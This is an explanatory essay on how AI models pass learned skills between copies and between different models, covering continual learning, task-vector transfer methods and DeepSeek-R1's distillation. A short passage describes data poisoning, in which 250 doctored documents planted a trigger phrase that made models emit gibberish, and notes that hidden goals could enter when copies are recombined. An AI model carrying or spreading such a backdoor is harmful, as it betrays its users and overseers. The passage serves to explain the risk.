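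Patel also expects each additional copy to add less. A thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might learn nothing new. How quickly this happens affects his forecast for competition. In December 2025 he thought rivals would soon reproduce any breakthrough, so no company would get far ahead. By August 2026 he expected the leader to have a stronger advantage, because the best model gets the most use and so has the most to learn from. That advantage will be modest if a smaller company's thousand consultants learn nearly everything that a million would.

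Individual learning also makes copies less efficient to run, because thousands of conversations can no longer share one set of weights if every copy changes its own. Patel estimates that running a personal set of weights for one person might be less than a hundredth as efficient as normal, which would cut the 29 million copies to fewer than 300,000. Adapters avoid much of this loss because different customers' adapters can share the same main model, but their small number of weights limits how much they can hold.

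Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agrees with Kurzweil that only the first machine should have to learn everything itself (*Richard Sutton*, interview with Patel). He calls starting the next machine from a copy a "huge savings" and expects this to matter much more than learning from people.

Sutton is less confident about bringing a copy's knowledge back into the original. An AI might send a copy of itself to study something very new, then find that the copy had changed too much to be reabsorbed. He also worries that a copy that could be reabsorbed might corrupt the original. What it brought back could contain viruses or hidden goals, which might change the AI in ways it did not want, or even destroy it. He thinks minds that can split and recombine will need a new kind of cybersecurity.

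Patel raises a more immediate version of this problem. If a model learns from all its users, some could try to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The largest models needed no more doctored documents than the smallest, though they had trained on over twenty times as much text. Producing gibberish is a mild harm, and the study did not test models that learn from their users. But a system that quickly spreads useful discoveries from one copy to all the others would spread a backdoor just as quickly.

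### What new learning does to old skills

Copies can pool what they learn through their weights only if a single copy can learn something new without losing what it already knew. Suppose the taxi network has learned the city price of 3 euros per kilometre and then trains only on airport rides at 2 euros. Its weight falls to 2, and the city price is lost. A network with many weights has room for both prices, but training only on airport rides can still overwrite the city price, because the gradient is computed only from the error on those rides.

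Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits. When they then taught it to add two, it soon lost the ability to add one. Sutton thinks modern networks still have this weakness, and cites it in the interview as evidence that they generalise badly.

The problem is easier to handle if developers keep the old data. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued pretraining language models, including one with 10 billion weights, on new text. They mixed in some of the old text and adjusted the learning rate, and the models performed about as well as ones trained from scratch on both collections. Dan Biderman and colleagues found the same year that models trained with adapters forget less than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but also tend to learn less.

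A network can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values, much as Nikishin's team reset parts of its game-playing agents.

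In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. He may be right, but the experiments mainly showed that networks could keep learning new tasks. A deployed copy would also have to remember the old ones, which needs a separate test.

### Continual learning in late 2026

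In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development. He wrote that AI systems were using text files to carry what they learned from one session to the next. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise compares current models to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, but argues that recent research may have brought learning through weight updates closer than most people assume.

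Experts have disagreed about the timing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem is a major obstacle, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. That December, he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

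One reader of Patel's June essay, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, put the date for even odds at the end of 2028 because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research before then. He imagined a gradual start, with developers fine-tuning a model on records of its recent work every week and later every day. This method would be crude but would require no new invention.

Another reader, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubted that human learning on the job is so different from reinforcement learning. People notice whether something went well or badly and adjust. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thought these were differences of degree and that models were improving at both. He added that learning efficiently from few examples might take a lot of computing power. In that case, even an AI that could learn on the job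 might not become superintelligent as fast as Patel suggests.

Patel's strongest evidence is how much local knowledge most jobs require. At a dinner, a biologist told him she had recently been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that training a network to do this would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and has a hundred other small tasks, so nobody will build a training process for each one. This is a good argument against relying on today's methods as long as people have to build those processes, but it is much weaker if AI systems can set up the training themselves, cheaply and without supervision.

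### What a copy does not bring with it

Copying a model's weights does not provide the hardware needed to run them. The people who downloaded LLaMA, for example, did not get Meta's data centres. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of fast memory just to hold them. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, which leaves little room for anything else. A file that takes 13 minutes to copy may therefore go unused for lack of a suitable machine, and running millions of copies requires something close to the original training cluster.

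A copied model also lacks the original's access to outside systems and data. If the original was used at a bank, the copy doesn't come with its passwords, customer records or permission to make payments. The copy may also lack the software that ran alongside the original. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, was much weaker without its search program. Someone who stole a carmaker's self-driving model would have its current skill, but not the millions of hours of driving records that the carmaker could use to train the next version.

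A skill copied from one robot to another may need adapting if their bodies differ. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Can Now Teach Each Other New Tricks* (2015) described how volunteers had taught a PR2 robot at Cornell University to pick up mugs and put them on upturned bowls. A Baxter robot at Brown University then used what the PR2 had learned to do the same task in a different setting. Baxter couldn't reuse the exact joint positions because its arms were different, so the Brown researchers had to work out a way to translate the commands. Ten years later, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini Robotics 1.5 needed no such translation for each task. The model could do some tasks on the humanoid robot Apollo and on a pair of Franka arms that it had seen only on ALOHA 2, which has two arms fixed to a table. Transfer also worked in the other direction. But the model had trained on data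 from all three kinds of robot, so it had already learned how each body moves.

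## Moving part of one network into another

In their 2008 debate, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI could pass on something it had learned to a second AI that had already learned other things. Copying the whole network doesn't achieve this, because it erases what the second AI had learned.

Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time, form their own concept of it, and build further ideas on that concept. He expected that their thoughts would then effectively be "written in a different language", even if the same programmers had built both AIs on the same architecture. Two such AIs might still exchange what they had learned with a fair amount of work. If their architectures differed, he expected that even agreeing on a way to state facts would take immense work.

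*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's evidence from the AI of the time, which was that a chess programmer could get a database of old games but not a database of what other programs had learned from them. He also expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, and thought it might become easier again only after one of them had already pulled far ahead.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a design that later seems obvious. He thought AI designs differed so much because visionaries like incompatible approaches, while companies that sell software try much harder to follow shared standards. He expected sharing to be easy once designs had converged, and groups that pooled their systems' knowledge would then usually beat loners who started from scratch.

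Both men thought this would affect how far one project could get ahead of the rest. Suppose a hundred companies each own an AI that learns one useful skill a month. If the AIs can trade skills, every company that trades gains about a hundred skills a month, and a company that doesn't trade gains one. To pull ahead without trading, a company's AI would have to learn faster than all the others combined. If skills can't be moved, each company has only what its own AI learns, so an AI that is slightly better at improving itself keeps its whole advantage and can use it to improve even faster. Yudkowsky expected one AI to outgrow the rest of the world this way within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

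### Two good networks with a useless average

The simplest way to combine two networks is to average their weights. This works for copies that start from the same weights and train separately for only a few hundred steps at a time, as in DiLoCo, but it usually fails for networks that started from different random weights. A network with two hidden units, which compute intermediate numbers between input and output, shows why.

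Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose network A computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x is 5, the first unit gives 5 and the second gives 0, so the output is 5. If x is −5, the units give 0 and 5, and the output is −5. The network always outputs x. Network B also outputs x, but its two hidden units are in the opposite order.

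| Network | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | always 0 |
| B with its units swapped back | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
| Average of A and the reordered B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |

Networks A and B behave identically, but averaging their weights gives a network that has lost everything they learned. If we first swap B's units back into A's order, along with the weights going in and out of them, the averaged network works.

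The order of the units in a layer doesn't affect the output, because the next layer adds up their contributions. Any unit can therefore learn any function during training, and which unit learns which function depends largely on the random initial weights. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, far too many to try.

Software can match the units without trying every possible pairing. It can compare their weights, or their responses to the same inputs, and pair the most similar ones. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa published a set of such methods under the name Git Re-Basin. They trained very wide image networks separately, matched their units, and could then average the weights with almost no loss in performance. This worked less well for narrower networks.

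Matching units one to one also requires both networks to have the same units. If one network detects stripes with a single unit while another spreads the same information over twenty, reordering the units cannot make them correspond.

### Adding what fine-tuning learned

Networks fine-tuned from the same base model mostly avoid this problem. They inherit the same units in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each unit keeps roughly the same function. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned many versions of an image model with different training settings and averaged the weights of the good ones. The averaged model often did better than the best single version. A large model made this way correctly classified 90.94 per cent of the pictures in the standard ImageNet test, a record at the time.

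Those versions had all learned the same task. To combine different tasks, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors later that year. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θᵢ for the weights after fine-tuning on task i, the task vector is

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀,

which records how much fine-tuning changed each weight. Engineers can then add several tasks to the base model at once:

θ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

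The coefficients α set how strongly each task counts.

Suppose a base taxi network charges 3 euros per kilometre and nothing for waiting time or luggage, so its three weights are (3, 0, 0). One version is trained on rides with waiting and ends up at (3, 0.5, 0). Another is trained on rides with bags and ends up at (3, 0, 1). Their task vectors are (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding both to the base gives (3, 0.5, 1), which correctly charges 9 euros for 2 kilometres, 4 minutes of waiting and one bag, even though neither version was trained on a ride with both extras.

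In a large network, the same weights take part in many tasks, so the vectors don't separate this neatly. But when the changes are small, the network's output responds almost linearly, so two changes made together have roughly the sum of their separate effects. Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for eight image tasks to one model, which kept on average about 91 per cent of the accuracy of eight separately fine-tuned models. They also trained GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which then wrote less toxic text.

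Vectors can also cancel each other. If one taxi network learns that night rides cost 4 euros per kilometre and another that airport rides cost 2, their vectors are +1 and −1, and adding both leaves the price at 3. Later methods reduce such conflicts. TIES, for example, drops small changes and, where some vectors would raise a weight and others would lower it, keeps only the changes in one direction.

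Finding good coefficients takes a lot of computation, since trying ten values for each of eight tasks means testing 100 million merged models. Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *αTransfer*, searched for coefficients on a small model and then used them on a larger one from the same family. Different combinations ranked very similarly on the language models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). For one pair of image models, the correlation was only 0.58. Searching on the small model was up to 20 times faster for language models. In the worst case on image models, accuracy was 7 percentage points lower than with a search on the large model, though still 7 points higher than with simple averaging.

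But only the coefficients pass from the small model to the large one, so engineers still have to fine-tune the large model on every task to get its task vectors.

### Translating a task vector for another model

This becomes a practical problem whenever a developer releases a new base model. A company that fine-tuned the old model on its own data has a task vector defined relative to the old model's weights. If the new model has wider layers, the vector doesn't even have the right shape.

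Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues proposed a method called THESEUS in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026). It translates a task vector from one network so that it can be used in another with a different architecture. The method is based on the idea that two networks trained on similar data may organise it similarly but represent it along different axes, like two maps of the same town with north at the top of one and on the left of the other. Distances and angles are the same on both maps, so a rotation can turn positions on one into positions on the other.

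To find the rotation, THESEUS shows both networks the same sample inputs and records their activations, the numbers that go in and out of each layer. Let H_A and H_B be tables of these numbers for the donor and the receiver, with one row for each piece of input. The method looks for the matrix T that makes

‖H_A T − H_B‖²

as small as possible, where T may rotate or reflect the data but not stretch it. A standard matrix calculation gives the answer directly, with no gradient steps. For the two-unit networks A and B, T would simply swap the units. In general it can also match one unit in the donor to a mixture of many in the receiver.

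THESEUS finds one such matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs, then converts the donor's task vector τ_A for that layer into

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in.

Read from right to left, the expression translates the receiver's input into the donor's axes, applies the change the donor learned, and translates the result back. If the layers have different widths, the matrices cover only the part of the representation the two networks share.

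The ban on stretching matters because a few sample inputs leave many directions almost untested, and an unrestricted fit can greatly exaggerate those directions. When Rinaldi and colleagues tried an unrestricted version with one batch of 32 pictures, the receiver's average accuracy fell from 58.8 to 42.4 per cent.

The researchers tested THESEUS on CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures and can label new ones without fine-tuning. The eight tasks included recognising traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite photos. With 1,600 sample pictures, vectors translated from a narrower model raised a wider model's accuracy from 58.8 to 69.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the wider model directly raised it to 90.4 per cent, so the translated vectors gave about a third of that improvement. Padding the narrower model's vectors with zeros to fit the wider model gave no improvement.

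In another experiment, both models had the same architecture but had learned from different collections of pictures, much like Yudkowsky's two AIs with the apple. Adding the donor's vectors unchanged improved the receiver by only 0.3 percentage points. TransFusion, which reorders the units, improved it by only 1.1 points, although reordering completely solves the two-unit example. THESEUS, which uses rotation, improved it by 15.2 points with 20 sample pictures per class. Direct fine-tuning improved it by 32.0 points.

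Transfer is harder when the receiver has more layers than the donor. Rinaldi and colleagues stretched a 12-layer donor to 24 layers by inserting a blend of neighbouring layers after each one. The donor's own accuracy fell to 8.5 per cent, but the vectors they derived from the stretched network still raised the larger receiver's accuracy from 73.6 to 80.2 per cent.

They also moved vectors from T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to the smaller T5-Large. They then froze the smaller model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. With 20 batches of examples, the translated vectors raised accuracy from 57.9 to 79.9 per cent. With 100 batches, they raised it only from 81.9 to 85.8, so the transfer is most useful when there is little training data. It can also speed up ordinary fine-tuning. In the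 image tests, a receiver that started with translated vectors reached in 50 steps the performance that otherwise took 150.

### Matching the errors as well

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, improved on these results by looking at how a task vector comes about. The gradient for the taxi network's one weight was 2 × (output − true fare) × distance. It is the product of an error signal from the output side and the input. The same is true of every layer in a large network. If x is the layer's input and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output, the gradient for its weights is gᵀx. Summing all the steps of fine-tuning, with learning rates η, gives

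τ = −Σ η gᵀx.

A task vector is thus made of inputs and error signals, and Son and colleagues argue that a translation should match both. Their method, BiCo, uses activations to find the rotation for the input side, as THESEUS does. It finds the rotation for the output side by matching the two models' gradients on sample inputs, which takes one backward pass through each model but no training.

The table gives average percentage accuracies from their tests on the same kinds of image task. The first and third rows are for samples of 100 pictures per task, and the second is for samples of five pictures per class.

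| Receiver | Untouched | Donor's vector added without translation | THESEUS | BiCo | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider than the donor | 57.7 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Same architecture, different pretraining data | 62.2 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| Wider and with more layers | 73.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 |

(The paper prints 70.3 for the untouched receiver in the last row, but the eight scores it lists average 73.0.)

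BiCo achieved about half the improvement that fine-tuning would have, without training the receiver. Both translations were necessary. In the second setting, with 100 samples, translating only the input side gave 61.2 per cent, slightly worse than leaving the receiver alone. Translating only the output side gave 70.5 per cent, and translating both gave 79.7 per cent.

BiCo can also lower accuracy when it has too few samples. With ten pictures, the wider receiver's accuracy on satellite photos fell from 42.5 to 39.7 per cent, but with 100 it rose to 80.9 per cent. The gains on language tasks were smaller. In the T5 test with 200 samples, the average rose from 71.1 to 76.1 per cent.

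THESEUS did worse in these tests than in its own paper, perhaps partly because Rinaldi and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best strength for each vector, while Son and colleagues added every vector at full strength. Sharply reducing a harmful vector's strength limits the damage it does. This would also explain why adding an untranslated vector lowered accuracy by 8 points in Son and colleagues' test of identical architectures, when Rinaldi and colleagues found it almost harmless.

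### Moving a direction instead of weights

Translating task vectors changes the receiver's weights. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead changed the receiver's activations as it generated text. Their Master Key Hypothesis holds that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's internal representation, and that a simple linear map can transfer this direction to another model.

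Their method, UNLOCK, has three steps. To transfer step-by-step reasoning, it works as follows:

1. The donor reads a set of questions twice, once with a request for only the answer and once with a request to reason step by step. At each layer, the software subtracts the first set of activations from the second and combines the differences into one direction, v, for example by averaging them.
2. The donor and the receiver read the same questions with the same prompt. The software fits a linear map between their activations, using only the directions in which these vary most, and uses it to translate v.
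3. While the receiver writes, the software pushes its activations h at each layer towards h/‖h‖ + αv/‖v‖, where α sets the strength, and then restores their original length.

Qwen1.5-14B was asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and it answered 180 metres. With a direction taken from the smaller Qwen1.5-7B, it worked through the problem and answered 540 metres.

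The effect on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, was often large. All scores are in per cent.

| Donor | Receiver | Receiver asked for the answer only | The same, with the donor's direction | Receiver asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| gemma-2-2B | gemma-2-9B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
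| gemma-2-9B | gemma-2-2B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | gemma-2-9B | 3.0 | 60.5 | 66.6 |

In the last row, the donor and the receiver come from different companies, but the direction worked about as well as one from the receiver's own family. Directions moved from small models to large ones generally helped more than the reverse, and gemma-2-2B barely improved.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried to transfer the mathematical ability that models gain after pretraining. Here v was the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A direction from Qwen3-4B raised the base Qwen3-14B's score on a set of exam questions from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, higher than the post-trained 14B model's 67.8 per cent.

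That comparison probably makes UNLOCK look better than it is, because the tests cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and left out the chat format that post-trained models are trained to use. The post-trained 4B model scored 75.6 per cent, higher than the larger post-trained model. Transfer from larger to smaller models was less reliable. With a direction from the 14B model, Qwen3-4B's score either rose from 52.3 to 58.9 per cent or fell to 49.5, depending on which questions the researchers used to find the direction. The base version of gemma-3-4B scored 15.5 per cent on its own and never more than 17.4 with a transferred direction, while its post-trained version scored 62.0.

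The method also has to be tuned for almost every pair of models and every test. The researchers had to use separate questions to find the best strength, number of questions and complexity of the map. When the map was too complex, Qwen1.5-14B sometimes answered English questions in Chinese.

### Whether the receiver already had the skill

A better score doesn't prove that a skill has moved, because the receiving model may already have had the skill without using it. This almost certainly happened with step-by-step reasoning. The direction from gemma-2-2B raised gemma-2-9B's score to 60.1 per cent, but gemma-2-2B itself solved only 13.3 per cent of the problems even when asked to reason step by step, so it can't have been the source of the larger model's ability. The larger model could already solve most of the problems, and the direction prompted it to reason step by step, as the sentence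 "Let's think step by step" does.

Mathematics is a less clear case, because the direction helped even though the researchers had already asked every model to reason step by step. But the changes look more like better use of existing knowledge than like new mathematics. The receiver began its answers with a narrower range of openings, such as "To solve the", repeated itself less and kept to the required format more consistently. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK brings out dormant abilities but can't add missing ones, which fits the poor results for the weakest models.

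The amount of information is also small. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 5,120 activations each, so a direction for every layer takes about 205,000 numbers, compared with some 14 billion weights. Like a short skill file, these directions can be effective only because the receiving model already contains nearly everything else required.

Task vectors provide better evidence that something has moved. Rinaldi and colleagues sent a random vector through the same translation as a check. It improved the wider receiver by less than half a percentage point, while the real vectors improved it by 6 to 11 points. The improvement therefore depended on what the donor had learned, and not just on the rotations and sample pictures.

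Even so, the receiver needs suitable features of its own. A taxi network without an input for waiting time can't use a price per minute, however well it is translated. Similarly, a vector for recognising traffic signs probably changes how the receiver uses shapes and colours it can already detect. That may be why the methods work between models that have learned from similar pictures or text, and why they recover only part of the improvement.

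A stricter test would use facts that appear only in the donor's training data, such as the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used to study how models store facts. If a translated vector let the receiver answer questions about these invented people, the information must have come from the donor. Recognising digits and judging sentences are weaker tests because pretraining teaches a model a lot about both.

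### Who was right about the apple

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* called Hanson the clear winner on trading learned content. AI designs had converged on neural networks, and largely on one architecture, the transformer. Developers routinely built new systems on the representations that older ones had learned, and could adapt a language model to handle pictures without enormous difficulty. People were also merging fine-tuned versions of image generators by averaging their weights. The review granted that people were doing the trading because AIs weren't independent enough to do it themselves.

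The review reached the same verdict on Yudkowsky's related prediction that improvements to one AI's program would be of little use to others. It pointed out that a better transformer would help with speech, text and images. Yudkowsky himself had acknowledged by 2011 that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques.

Some readers disagreed strongly in the comments. One thought that averaging weights worked only for image generators and that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's outputs. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which Yudkowsky's view predicts and which would be very surprising if Hanson were right.

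A third reader corrected the claim about image generators, citing research in which averaging also worked for language models if they shared an initialisation and the early part of their training. The first reader accepted this but considered the condition a huge obstacle, because most large language models don't share a starting point. That was a fair objection in 2023. Merging shows that models built from the same base can share capabilities, but Yudkowsky's two AIs had formed their concepts separately.

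The results from 2026 address that case more directly and support part of what each man said. Yudkowsky was right that separate learning produces incompatible descriptions, even in networks with the same architecture, and adding an untranslated vector was useless or harmful. But he overestimated how much work translation would take, at least for these models. A hundred pictures and some matrix arithmetic were enough to carry over about half of the benefit of fine-tuning, even to a receiver of a different size. The convergence Hanson forecast helps explain this, since all the models in these experiments are transformers and many learned from similar data.

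These results do not yet show that skills can be moved freely between AIs. The image models were small, the language models had at most 14 billion weights, and fine-tuning the receiver directly still gave much better results on the image tasks. A company with enough examples to fine-tune its own model has little reason to accept half the benefit from a transfer.

Trading knowledge between models may also have become less necessary because the models have converged. One reader of the review suggested that language models learn much the same things because they train on much the same text, so joining two of them adds little. Each developer can get much of the same knowledge by pretraining its own model on text. Hanson hadn't expected this. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

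These methods help rivals keep up with a leading project only if they can access the internals of its model. THESEUS, BiCo and UNLOCK all need the donor's internal activations, and the first two also need its weights from before and after fine-tuning. Companies that keep their best models secret provide neither, so their gains may stay within the company like any trade secret, even if translating between networks becomes easy. A rival that can only send the model questions and read its replies has to train on those replies instead.

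## DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, doesn't require the other model's weights or a matching architecture. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, and six smaller models trained on about 800,000 answers. One of the six did much better on a mathematics test than a model of the same size that had learned through trial and error.

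### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They suspected that people had been slow to explore it because people identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different network could have the same knowledge. They preferred to think of knowledge as the way a network turns inputs into outputs. On this view, two networks have the same knowledge if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if their weights differ.

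Suppose a language model has to continue "She poured the milk into the", and only the words "glass", "bowl" and "piano" are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 60, 39 and 1 per cent, while the untrained student gives each a third. The loss is

−Σ p log q,

where p is the target probability for a word, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all the words. In ordinary pretraining, p is 1 for the word that actually comes next and 0 for the others. In distillation, p is the teacher's probability. The student's loss starts at 1.10 and falls to 0.72 when it matches the teacher exactly. It can't reach zero because the teacher is uncertain too.

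A network gives each word a score before it outputs probabilities. The gradient for a word's score is q − p, and training raises the score when the gradient is negative.

| | glass | bowl | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Gradient if the text says "glass" | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient from the teacher's probabilities | −0.27 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

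Training on the text lowers the probability of "bowl" as much as that of "piano", although people often pour milk into bowls. The student would need many more sentences about milk to learn this from text, but it can learn it from the teacher in one step.

When a teacher network is very confident, the probabilities it gives to wrong answers may be too small to affect the student's loss. A network that reads handwritten digits might give a certain 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided both networks' scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 20, the 3 becomes half as likely as the 2, and the 7 about a third as likely, so the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

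Their large digit-reading network made 67 errors on the test pictures. A smaller one made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. After they corrected one number that made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, though it had never seen one. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for other digits. (Language models can even pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them.)

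Users of a commercial chatbot usually see only its written answers. But if the teacher completes the sentence about milk a hundred times, it will write "glass" about 60 times and "bowl" about 39 times. Ordinary training on these sentences therefore gives about the same average gradient as training on the teacher's probabilities. Text carries the same information, but less efficiently. Training on text also works when the two models divide words into tokens differently, and developers can discard bad answers before training the student.

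### How R1-Zero learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, without worked solutions. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct results and the required layout, but nothing judged the reasoning. Each answer's advantage, which determines how training treats it, is

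(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much each step can change the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward for correctness and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. So the method only works if the base model already gets some of the questions right.

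R1-Zero learned slowly because it might write thousands of tokens and receive only one score for them, whereas a model trained by distillation has a target for every token. Alan Turing's imaginary child, who had to guess a poem from blows alone, learned slowly for a similar reason.

DeepSeek measured R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Over 10,400 training steps, in which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, its accuracy on the exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and as it began to check its own work, it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often.

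But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

R1-Zero may have learned partly from other models' answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek also trained on its outputs deliberately. To test whether reinforcement learning could work without such help, DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1, the first of these reasoning models. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore produced some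 of the skill in a model that could not have learned from o1's answers, but far less than in the larger R1-Zero.

### Two ways to train the same model

An intermediate version of R1, which scored 74.0 per cent on AIME, generated most of the data for the smaller models. DeepSeek had it answer each question several times and kept only the correct, readable answers, about 600,000 in all. Another 200,000 samples, taken partly from the data for an earlier model, covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. The roughly 800,000 samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens.

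DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on these samples, going through the samples two or three times and using no reinforcement learning. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. To test whether a smaller model could learn the same things by itself, DeepSeek separately trained one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives percentage scores for both versions.

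| Test | Reinforcement learning | Training on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The 25.6-point difference on AIME equals nearly 8 of the 30 problems. The distilled model also came within 1.4 points of the version of R1 that generated its training examples, though it has only about a twentieth as many weights.

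DeepSeek didn't say how many chip-hours it took to train the 32-billion-weight model by either method, but the computation can be roughly estimated from its training settings. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote at least 5 million answers and trained on them, while in distillation it trained on 800,000 samples two or three times. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes about 6. If the model's own answers were as long on average as the samples, reinforcement learning took about 7 × 10²¹ operations and distillation about 2 × 10²¹. The difference in chip time was probably larger, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time.

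Alibaba's Qwen team published the chip-hours for a similar comparison in May 2025. They started with an 8-billion-weight model that had already been through one round of distillation and scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 chip-hours, while another kind of distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800. In this kind, the student writes the answers and the teacher provides its own probabilities for every token, so the student gets corrections where it goes wrong.

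These figures leave out the cost of the teacher model. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero at 202,000 dollars, training R1 at 82,000 and creating the fine-tuning data at 10,000. By the company's account, the model they started from had cost another 5.6 million dollars to train. None of these sums include salaries or failed experiments. Nearly all the money therefore went into producing a system that could reason well in the first place, while the 10,000-dollar set of its answers was used to train six smaller models.

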